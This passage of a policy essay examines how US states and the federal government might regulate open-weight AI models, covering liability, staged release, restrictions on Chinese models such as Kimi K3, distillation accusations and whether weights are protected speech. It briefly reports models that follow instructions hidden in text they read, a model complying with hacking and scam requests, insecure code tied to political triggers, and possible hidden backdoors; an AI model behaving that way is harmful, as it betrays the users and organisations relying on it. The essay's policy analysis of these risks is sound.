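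Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's final law has no audit requirement, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described, but if the audit takes place months after the company published the weights, it can only improve the next release.

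California's legislators also considered an amendment requiring developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down in an emergency. A California State Assembly analysis describes the amendment, but the enacted law does not include this disclosure in the report it requires. Specialists would already have known that developers cannot shut down copies of open-weight models that others have downloaded, but a hospital choosing a model might not have.

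The state laws cover few of the people who handle open weights. Under the RAISE Act, companies that only host other developers' models or build on them are not frontier developers. California's law counts only the computing power that a person has used or intends to use, so a hobbyist who lightly alters a huge model does not take on the original developer's duties. The compute threshold probably excludes Kimi K3. The laws may improve what large American companies do before publishing a model, but they have little effect on today's strongest open models.

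### Who should pay for harm

These state laws let officials fine developers, but they don't settle who should compensate the victims. Suppose a criminal uses an altered open model, running on rented servers, to shut down a hospital's computers. Up to four parties contributed to the harm:

| Party | What it controlled | When it most clearly deserves to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing and the release date | It published despite test results showing serious danger |
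| Fine-tuner | The changes to the model | It trained the model for attacks and advertised the result |
| Host | The customer's access | It ignored a specific warning about the customer |
| User | The attack | Always, since the harm was deliberate |

The attacker is most to blame, but the hospital may never find them. If the other parties each pay only for their own share of the fault, the hospital may recover little. If it can collect the full amount from any of them, it will sue the richest, which may have done very little wrong. One option, in California's vetoed bill SB 1047, was to keep the original developer partly responsible for a fine-tuned version unless the fine-tuning was very large.

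Liability has a real advantage over a threshold because the government doesn't have to know in advance which models are dangerous. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its release will contribute to $1 billion in damage, and that a court would assign it 20% of the bill. Its expected cost is:

0.01 × 0.20 × $1 billion = $2 million

If a developer faces $2 million in expected damages, and $500,000 of extra testing would halve the chance of harm, the testing saves it $1 million in expected damages. A developer that cared only about money would pay for the tests even if no regulator required them.

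This calculation depends on victims proving their case. If they succeed only one time in ten, the expected cost falls to $200,000 and the testing saves $100,000, so it no longer pays for itself. The hospital would have to show that the attacker used a model, trace it to a particular release, and show that without that release the attack would not have happened or would have done less damage. The developer could answer that the attacker would otherwise have bought resold access to a closed model.

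Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules of proof. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court let a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken sue several manufacturers, because she could not identify which one had made the pills. Each manufacturer was liable according to its share of the market. This approach is poorly suited to AI models. The drug makers had sold nearly the same product, but models differ greatly in what they can do for an attacker, and download counts are a poor guide to who uses a model for crime.

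Liability may give small developers too little incentive to test. A startup with $5 million can't pay a $200 million share of the damage, so its expected cost is at most $50,000, too little to justify $500,000 of testing. Requiring insurance would fix the incentive, but insurers might charge more than the startup could afford or refuse to cover open releases, which would effectively ban small developers from releasing open models. A university or an unpaid programmer might stop publishing even harmless models for fear of legal bills. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive avoids some of this by excluding free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

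The size of a penalty may also matter less than lawmakers expect. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and Kleinberg, 2025) examines a developer's choice of whether to release a model under an open-source rule. Whether a larger penalty or a different definition of openness changes that choice depends on how good the model is to begin with, so the same fine could deter some developers and have no effect on others.

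Liability seems most useful against parties that courts can reach and that knew what they were doing, such as a developer that hid alarming test results or a business that sold a model trained for attacks. It is a poor main defense against mass-casualty attacks, because the damage would be irreversible and greater than any defendant could pay for.

### Monitoring with readiness to act

In July 2024 the US government chose to monitor open-weight models without restricting them. President Biden had ordered a study from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence on risks, compare it with indicators chosen in advance, and be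 ready to act, possibly by restricting some releases.

President Trump rescinded Biden's underlying order in January 2025, but some of the monitoring that the NTIA recommended continues. CAISI, also in the Commerce Department, tests leading open models and publishes the results. The government has not announced what result would make it act, however, and its 2026 framework for reviewing models reportedly exempts open ones.

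This approach avoids restricting harmless models on a guess, but the warning may come from a model that is already public, and the next release may follow too soon for a government to respond. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026, and six weeks later Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, which got much further in AISI's simulated network attack. A government that had taken GLM-5.2 as its warning would have had six weeks to test it, agree on a response and find a way to influence a Chinese company. An indicator is useful only if it triggers a response well before models become dangerous enough to restrict.

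### Releasing in stages

A developer can gain some of this time by widening access gradually. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four versions of increasing size between February and November. A developer today might first offer a hosted model, then give the weights to selected laboratories, and publish them only if neither stage reveals a serious problem. Özcan and colleagues favor a tiered system of this kind, in which developers earn wider release by demonstrating safety.

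Hosting a model first shows how customers use it but not what a hostile downloader could turn it into, so the laboratories have to fine-tune the weights themselves. The eleven days that Kimi K3 spent as a hosted model were enough to notice a glaring fault but hardly enough for this fine-tuning. Each laboratory that holds the weights is also another place they could leak from.

Staging can also give defenders a head start. Anthropic first shared its Mythos model with selected organizations, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. CEPS objects that early access helps only those who receive it, and reports that the EU's own cybersecurity agency spent weeks petitioning for it. A small hospital without access benefits only indirectly, if its software suppliers use the time to fix flaws. Staging also requires a developer to be willing to stop at the end of a stage, and a developer that has already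 announced its release date may not be.

### A safe harbor for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes an antitrust "safe harbor" for companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and AI companies want Congress to protect them from it when they cooperate on security, including against Chinese distillation of their models.

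The offer is worth most to companies if antitrust law prevents useful cooperation. Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint safety testing, but there is little direct evidence of this. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models in 2025, and Lawfare suggests only that legal worries may explain why they used models that were already public.

An approval rule gives a company that wants to publish its model a reason to make it look safe. The proposal would instead give a company that wants the antitrust protection, but would rather keep its model closed, a reason to make the model look dangerous or to offer a weak model as its "capable" release. Congress would have to define "capable" and decide how many evaluations a company could fail before losing the protection.

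The evaluation could keep a dangerous American model from becoming public if its developer accepts the bargain. It would not affect foreign developers or American companies that decline, except by giving their users a better alternative. The institute also reports that leading companies keep even old models closed partly because they fear distillation, so some may not think the bargain worthwhile.

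*Position* (2025), a paper on AI regulation, proposes requiring leading laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their models. Outside researchers could then study how the models work and test safeguards on them without having the full-size weights. This is less risky than publishing the originals, but a small model may lack the abilities that make a large one dangerous, and a safeguard that works on one may fail on the other.

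### Paying for safer open models

Governments could also fund open models. California's SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing service, and New York has an academic computing consortium, Empire AI. Facilities like these could be used to build safer open models, though neither exists specifically for that purpose.

The most useful project might be to train a large model without dangerous biological material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this kind of filtering on small models, and it still needs a trial at a much larger scale. A training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $17 million at DeepSeek's prices, and a fair test would need a second, unfiltered model for comparison. Staff, data and failed attempts would add to the cost. Companies have little reason to pay for the experiment because their competitors could use the results for free.

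If the filtering worked, other developers could copy it, and hospitals or universities would have a safer model to build on, but someone planning an attack would download a different model. Public money can therefore reduce accidental harm and make safeguards cheaper for developers who want them, but it can't make a careless developer use them.

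## Restrictions on using and hosting foreign models

No American agency could have stopped Moonshot AI from publishing Kimi K3. A government in that position can still decide which models its agencies buy, which ones domestic cloud companies may host, and which ones domestic firms may run on their own computers. Rules on hosts would affect most American users of Kimi K3, since few of them own servers that can run it.

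These rules have little effect on people abroad. A criminal in another country can download Kimi K3 and use it against an American hospital, whatever American law requires of hosts. Restrictions on use therefore do more to protect a country from flaws in the models its own people rely on than from attackers who use the same models.

### Kimi K3 and the distillation dispute

Moonshot AI opened access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), it was the largest open-weight model yet and ranked third on the evaluator Artificial Analysis's index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Moonshot AI's own results, K3 scored 81.2 on FrontierSWE, a programming test, between Fable's 86.6 and Sol's 71.3. In the same results, it was further behind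 Fable on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, scoring 43.5 to Fable's 53.3 when neither used tools.

Kimi K3 was also cheap. Moonshot AI charged $3 per million input tokens, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with $5 for Sol and $10 for Fable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* describes the model as slow and apparently "hungry for tokens", so the saving on a whole task may be smaller. If it needed three times as many tokens as Fable for the same job, it would cost nearly as much.

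Days before the weights came out, the Trump administration accused Moonshot AI of theft. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the company had distilled Fable to build Kimi K3. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that he defended "legitimate" distillation, which makes smaller and more efficient models, and condemned covert, large-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Moonshot AI denied distilling other models, and Beijing called the accusations baseless, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

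Several researchers doubted that distillation explained much of Kimi K3's ability. Just Security reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train models, thought Fable had probably come out too late for Moonshot AI to distill it. The dates partly support him, since the June export order had kept Fable switched off for about half of the five weeks before Kimi K3 appeared. According to Uren, Dean Ball of OpenAI also wrote that distillation could not explain away the model's performance. His view deserves some weight because his employer competes with Moonshot AI and has made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

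Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot AI clearly distilled Claude models, probably including Fable, but that distillation is far from a full explanation of Kimi K3's performance. He notes that K3 falls exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models in a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, so there is no sudden jump to attribute to distilling Fable. This doesn't rule out distillation in general, because the earlier models may have benefited from it too.

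On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then widened the accusation in an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the advisory lists the American models each company targeted and how the company disguised its requests.

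The agencies described billions of tokens of exchanges. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion used in DeepSeek-V3's main phase of training. But developers use much less data in the later stages, when they teach a model to reason and act as an agent, so a few billion tokens from a stronger model could matter a great deal there. The advisory is good evidence that companies harvested outputs on a large scale, but weaker evidence of how much this improved their models.

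Cutting off the supply of reasoning text might help show how much effect distillation has. In October, Anthropic reported that new defenses had reduced the reasoning text people could extract from its models by 90 to 99 percent (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). By late November, Chinese companies were delaying major releases, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5 (The News International, 2026, *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts*). But the US government also restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers that month, so either change could have caused the delays.

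### What an Entity List designation would do

The Entity List is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025) explains that the list governs what people send to a listed organization. BIS has no authority over imports, and a listing does not prohibit purchases from the organization, although BIS advises caution in any dealings with it. If BIS listed Moonshot AI, an American could still download Kimi K3 and run it. Axios has described listing Chinese AI developers as "effectively cutting off U.S. access without a license", which is much broader than the restriction BIS describes.

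Z.ai is already on the list under its other name, Zhipu. Even so, the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

A listing would have more effect on what Moonshot AI could get from the United States. The company would have more trouble buying American chips and software, which might slow development of its next model. An American engineer who found a fault in Kimi K3 could publish a fix, because the export regulations don't cover published material, but might need a license to send the company unpublished technology.

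Even this limited step has been politically difficult. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), a committee of officials from several departments approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies in 2025, but the administration held off for fear of angering Beijing. Zhou found that by mid-October 2026 the government had not listed any open-weight developer over distillation.

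Treasury sanctions could do more, because they can restrict both what Americans supply to a company and what they receive from it. Moonshot AI requires large hosts of Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement. If sanctions prohibited those agreements, large American hosts could not get permission to offer the model, but small hosts and private users would not need permission. Lawyers might still disagree about whether using a free copy counts as dealing with the company.

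### Rules for hosts

The Commerce Department has another power that fits hosting better. Its program on information and communications technology lets it prohibit transactions that expose Americans to technology from foreign adversaries. Just Security argues that the department could use it to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese programming interfaces, and cites two precedents:

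- In June 2024 the department banned the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. It reasoned that Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and that antivirus software has privileged access to its users' computers.
- In January 2025 it restricted a whole category of technology for internet-connected cars if companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction had designed, developed or supplied it.

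The reasoning behind the Kaspersky ban applies only partly to open-weight models. Antivirus software keeps receiving updates from its maker, any of which could be malicious. A downloaded model doesn't change unless its owner installs a new version, and it can run without any connection to China. But its developer could still have trained it to behave badly in response to a hidden trigger, and testers might not find that trigger.

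A supply-chain rule for models would also face a legal problem. The program relies on the president's emergency economic powers, which Congress has said do not cover "informational materials". Companies that host models would probably argue that weights are informational materials.

The Trump administration considered four measures in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*: Entity List designations, draft supply-chain rules, a security advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models, and an executive order on hosting. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. Some of those officials have since left, and Kimi K3 revived interest in the measures.

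The proposed order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. No host could honestly give that guarantee for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so the order could have amounted to a ban on commercial hosting. Liability alone would be less drastic and would give hosts a reason to test the models they sell, which they currently have little reason to do. According to Just Security, Microsoft states in its documentation that the models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves customers to assess the risks.

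A bank or hospital might drop a Chinese model if the National Security Agency issued an advisory against it, even though an advisory is not binding. Ball predicted that officials would create just enough "regulatory risk" to make regulated companies back away from Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. He also warned that frightening the big cloud companies would drive startups to "sketchier providers". Such pressure is hard to challenge in court because there may be no order to challenge. The September 2026 advisory differed from the one officials had considered. It warned American developers to protect their models and did not tell anyone to stop using Chinese ones.

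### Government purchases and bills in Congress

Congress has gone furthest in restricting the government's own use of foreign AI. Section 1532 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, bans the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek and its parent company, High Flyer, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Pentagon must also remove such AI from its systems and devices. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban for purposes such as research and counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

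The ban extends to contractors. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) says that no contractor may use these tools, but another law firm, Freshfields, describes a prohibition on using them while performing defense or intelligence contracts. Under Freshfields's narrower reading, a company that sells engines to the Air Force could still use a Chinese model to write advertisements for lawnmowers.

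The Senate's version of the next defense bill would name ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai. Zhou reports that section 1651 of the bill also covers models "substantially derived" from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. This would stop a vendor from renaming Kimi K3 and selling it to the Pentagon, but it could also cover an American model trained on a Chinese model's outputs. It is unclear how much such training would make a model "substantially derived." By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

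Two other bills would reach beyond defense. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on October 1, 2026, would prohibit all federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, from January 2025, would go much further and prohibit importing AI technology developed in China. That would plausibly cover private citizens' downloads, but it is hard to say who the importer is when someone in the United States downloads a model from an American website. Moonshot AI, for example, distributes Kimi K3 through Hugging Face, an American company.

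| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it stop a private company with no government customers from running downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ban (section 1532) | Law | No |
| Entity List designations over distillation | Threatened | No |
| Treasury sanctions | Threatened | Unclear |
| Supply-chain rule | Drafted in 2025 and dropped | Yes, if it covered use |
| Order on hosts' liability | Considered in 2025 and dropped | No |
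| Advisory against Chinese models | Considered in 2025 and dropped | No |
| Advisory on distillation | Published in September 2026 | No |
| Senate defense bill (section 1651) | Before Congress | No |
| China FIREWALL Act | Before Congress | No |
| Hawley's import ban | Before Congress | It might prohibit the download |

### Four different complaints

Supporters of restrictions argue that Chinese companies steal American technology, that their models have hidden flaws and biases, that criminals can misuse the models, and that cheap Chinese models hurt American companies. They often raise these concerns together, but a measure that addresses one may do nothing about the others.

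| Complaint | Measures that address it | What a domestic ban on use would add |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of technology | Blocking suspicious accounts, lawsuits, sanctions, limits on chips | Some lost revenue for the developer |
| Hidden flaws or bias | Published tests, procurement rules, limits on sensitive uses | Protection from flaws that tests miss |
| Misuse | Tests before release, monitoring by hosts, better defenses | Very little |
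| Competition | Better or cheaper American models | Fewer rivals for American companies, at their customers' expense |

If the complaint is that a company made its model through theft, the natural response is to punish that company or prevent it from doing the same again. Distillation is not always theft. The Atlantic Council argues for judging it by how a developer got access to the outputs and used them, and favors enforcing the laws against fraud and trade-secret theft. An essay in Just Security suggests that Anthropic could take a complaint to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing goods from the country. That route looks weaker than the essay implies, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's power covers physical articles, not files sent electronically.

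There is evidence for the complaint that the models themselves are flawed. Just Security cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a request mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. A rate of 20 in 100 attempts, for example, would rise to as many as 30. CAISI found that Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions and are unusually easy to hijack with instructions hidden in the text they read. Running a model on American servers keeps the user's data out of China but does not fix these flaws. How serious they are depends on the model's use, since a false claim about Tiananmen Square matters more in a history lesson than in a program that sorts invoices.

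The risk of misuse is the weakest reason for a domestic ban. One DeepSeek model complied with all of CAISI's requests for help with hacking and scams, but anyone can strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model too. A ban on hosting might even make misuse harder to detect, because some customers would move from American hosts, which can keep logs, to private copies or foreign hosts. A ban would also take the models away from defenders. After the intrusion into its systems, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on a closed American model had blocked its work.

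A ban would address the commercial complaint more directly than the others. Axios quotes a source close to the administration as saying that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies propose banning open-source models. Opponents of restrictions also have commercial interests. Nvidia, for example, signed a July letter defending open weights and sells the chips used to run them. One way to tell a security rule from a commercial one is to ask whether the government would apply it to an American model with the same flaw.

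### Test every model, or restrict Chinese ones?

Two essays in Just Security in August 2026 proposed testing as an alternative to an immediate ban, but they disagreed about what should follow.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes making access to the American market conditional on tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and of the risk that humans could lose control of it. The same conditions would apply to American and Chinese models, open or closed. Regulators could withdraw a model if later tests found a problem. Under the proposal, a neutral international agency would ideally do the testing.

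The other essay, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, proposes starting with public tests of Chinese models. The government would then add standards for hidden backdoors, hijacking and political bias. These would be voluntary at first, and cloud companies and government buyers could write them into contracts. The test results would also give the Commerce Department evidence for restricting particular Chinese models, developers or uses under its supply-chain powers. The author estimates that adequate government testing would cost $60 million a year and thinks no current Chinese model would come close to passing.

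The two proposals differ most when an American model fails testing. Under *Regulate, Don't Ban*, it would lose access to the market just as a Chinese model would. Under *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, it might lose customers, but the supply-chain powers would not apply because they concern foreign adversaries. The justification for treating Chinese models differently is that no test can rule out a deliberately hidden fault, and a developer under Beijing's control is more likely to have planted one. This is a reasonable argument for keeping Chinese models out of weapons systems and power grids, but it is much less persuasive for ordinary business software, where the government would be restricting them because of a fault that nobody has found.

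Equal treatment has problems too. The tests in *Regulate, Don't Ban* cover catastrophic dangers, so a model that wrote insecure code or distorted history could pass. And if regulators tested open-weight models without their safeguards, as they should, the same standard could exclude the strongest open models, wherever they were made, while admitting more capable closed models.

### A fine-tuned model on a company's own servers

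The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model locally, or to a startup that improves one. Suppose an insurer in Ohio downloads Kimi K3, fine-tunes it on old claims and runs the result on its own servers. Only its employees use the model, and no data goes to China.

No restriction adopted so far prevents this. The insurer is not exporting anything or hosting the model for others. If it sold policies to the Pentagon, it could not use the model for that work. Fine-tuning would probably not exempt the model, since Moonshot AI developed the original.

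Under *Regulate, Don't Ban*, the insurer could use Kimi K3 if the model had passed the tests. If it had failed, American websites could not offer it, but the insurer might already have a copy. A market-access rule might not cover a company that doesn't offer the model to others, so lawmakers would have to regulate private use as well. They would also have to decide whether the fine-tuned version needed its own test, although training on insurance claims is unlikely to make a model better at building weapons.

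The standards proposed in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* are mainly for cloud companies, coding platforms and software vendors, so they would affect the insurer only if it bought the model through one of them. A supply-chain rule could cover the insurer directly if the rule prohibited use. If that rule followed the one for cars, it would depend on who developed the original model, so fixing every known flaw would not exempt the insurer, although it could under a rule that depended only on test results.

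The insurer's most realistic danger is that a customer hides instructions in a claim form and the model follows them. The tests that *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes would cover this weakness, but the three dangers that *Regulate, Don't Ban* lists do not clearly include it. An American model could have the same weakness, so the insurer would need the test wherever its model came from.

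## Whether weights are protected speech in the United States

A developer barred from publishing its weights, or a cloud company barred from hosting Kimi K3, could ask a US court to strike down the rule under the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. Courts have applied the amendment to computer code since the 1990s. No court appears to have decided whether it applies to model weights, and the rulings on code support different answers.

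### How courts test a rule on speech

A court first decides whether the First Amendment covers an activity. Plenty of conduct conveys something without counting as speech. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) observes that robbing a bank would be an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it. If the First Amendment doesn't cover an activity, the government needs only a rational reason to restrict it, and courts nearly always uphold the restriction.

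If the First Amendment covers the activity, the court then decides whether the rule restricting it is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based rule singles out speech for its subject or viewpoint, as a ban on speeches about a war would. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such rules, so the government must have a compelling interest and show that no less restrictive rule would serve it. A content-neutral rule, such as a limit on noise at night, restricts speech for reasons unrelated to what the speaker says. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to these rules, which requires an important government interest and a rule that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

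Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before publication instead of punishing it afterward. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, over the government's objections. In a rare exception in 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could do irreparable harm, which is also the main argument for reviewing open weights before release. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. An order against an American open-weight model could become pointless in the same way if a foreign developer released an equally capable one.

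Code is hard to fit into this scheme because the same text can explain an idea to a reader and make a machine do something.

### The encryption and DVD cases

In the 1990s, US export rules required a license to publish strong encryption software online, and three people who wanted to share source code challenged them in court.

The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a book on cryptography that had source code printed in it, but required a license for a diskette containing the same code. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a district court in Washington assumed that the code was speech but upheld the rule as a content-neutral measure aimed at what the diskette could do. The appeals court later sent the case back without deciding the constitutional question.

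The mathematician Daniel Bernstein had more success in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In 1999 a divided panel held that encryption source code is expressive because cryptographers use it to state their ideas precisely and check each other's work. The panel struck down the licensing rule as a prior restraint that gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little recourse to a court. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the rehearing never happened because the government had loosened its rules. People still often cite *Bernstein*, although it binds no court. It is also of limited help with weights, because it left open whether object code, the version that a computer runs, is expressive. The majority had no evidence that anyone used object code to express ideas.

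Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show students how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. The court called for intermediate scrutiny and returned the case to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules on encryption met that standard. *Junger* remains binding in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

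In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit considered a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. Eric Corley had posted its source code and object code. The court treated both as speech when one programmer shares them with another. It still upheld the ban on distributing the program, because the law applied to the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not to any idea in the code.

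A developer could convince a court that weights are speech and still lose. *Junger* and *Corley*, the two binding decisions most favorable to code, both call for intermediate scrutiny. Only the *Corley* court finished applying that test, and it upheld the restriction.

### Defense Distributed's gun files

The closest precedent for export controls on open weights is a case about files for 3D-printing guns. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down its files because posting them online might be an unlicensed export of weapons data. The company sued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let it publish the files while the case continued, partly because they would stay online forever even if the government eventually won. The court did not decide whether the files were speech.

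The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. According to the Second Amendment Foundation's *Defense Distributed v. Platkin*, the company did so under a State Department license and other authorization. Control of such files later moved to BIS, whose exclusion for published material does not cover them. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) reports that New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop, and that the state's legislature made it a crime to give code that could program a 3D printer to make a gun to anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun manufacturer.

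Defense Distributed challenged that law, and on February 12, 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against it. Writing for a unanimous panel, Krause agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but held that it does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. A court has to consider five things:

- what kind of code it is, such as source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
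- what the code is for
- what, if anything, it communicates

The court dismissed the case because the company had not explained what its gun files were or how people used them, and had turned down a chance to add those details. It did not decide that gun files fail this test.

In the opinion, Krause rejected the comparison of code to a musical score, since playing music is always expressive but running a program often isn't. She also rejected the argument that the files were speech just because they were information, citing rulings that deny First Amendment coverage to navigational charts. A developer therefore can't win in the Third Circuit just by showing that weights contain information.

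The company has asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) argues that code which communicates something is speech even if it also does something, and that a court should consider the code's function only later, when weighing the government's reasons for the rule. The petition stresses that gun files "do not self-execute", because printing a gun takes other software, materials and human judgment. An AI developer could make a similar point, since a weights file does nothing until someone loads it into a program, although loading a model takes much less judgment than building a gun.

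Blackman and Flores report that a Florida district court adopted the five considerations two weeks after the Third Circuit's decision. New Jersey initially chose not to answer the petition, but the Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that the justices requested a response in September and that the state filed one on November 25. As of early December, the justices had not decided whether to take the case. If they do, they could settle how courts should treat functional code, which would affect weights too, or they could decide the case on the separate question of whether it belongs in Texas or New Jersey.

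### The argument that weights are speech

The argument for protecting open weights has three premises: code can be speech, weights are relevantly like code, and publishing weights communicates something.

Even the Third Circuit accepts the first premise, but the second is harder to defend. Weights and code both determine what a computer does, but the successful cases concerned source code, which people write and read. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, objects that weights function mainly as instructions for machines. That makes them look more like object code, which *Corley* covers but *Bernstein* left open. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

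Weights may count as speech even though nobody reads them the way programmers read source code. Reading Kimi K3's weights at one number a second would take almost 89,000 years, but people don't read the numbers in a music file either, and a law against sharing recordings of protest songs would plainly restrict speech. The comparison with music helps developers only so far, because a music file reproduces a particular song that someone composed, while a model produces answers that its developer has never seen.

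A better reply is that researchers can study weights with software, even though they can't read them by eye. For example, they can trace how a model represents a concept or compare its weights before and after further training. O'Brien and colleagues' work on filtering out biological knowledge depended on being able to retrain models and examine what changed. A developer that publishes weights alongside a paper lets other scientists check its claims, much as the court in *Bernstein* described cryptographers doing with source code. This evidence also fits the Third Circuit's test, which depends on how people use the code.

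One person might download a model's weights to study how the model represents deception, while another downloads the same file to attack a hospital. The Third Circuit directs courts to consider the particular use that a rule burdens, but a ban on publishing weights burdens every use at once. A court might conclude that the First Amendment covers the release because researchers use the weights, but still uphold the ban because attackers can use them too.

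### Who is speaking, and who is listening?

Another objection is that training, not an author, sets each number in a weights file, so it is hard to say what the developer is expressing. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) answers that developers make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated some of social media companies' choices about what to show users as protected editorial judgments.

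This reply works better for some parts of a model than for others. Training a model to discuss religion respectfully reflects a view about how to speak. The model's ability to find flaws in a browser doesn't express a view in the same way, and that ability would worry a regulator most. McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that the First Amendment limits regulation of the documents in which companies set out their models' values. That claim is stronger than the claim about weights, because people write those documents in ordinary language.

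The *Moody* decision also gives developers reason for caution. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted that an algorithm can carry out a human's expressive choice, but doubted whether an AI system does so when it makes the judgment itself. A Florida judge applied her reasoning in May 2025, in a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used a Character.AI chatbot. According to Steven Weisburd Research Portal's *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*, the judge declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. However, this was an early ruling by a single district judge, who did allow the company to invoke its users' First Amendment rights.

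Those users' rights may matter more than the developer's. Americans have a right to receive information as well as to publish it, and Barthold argues that the right to receive it applies whatever the source. If so, it wouldn't matter that a model has no author. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models are themselves a form of "pure speech", so rules aimed at them should face strict scrutiny.

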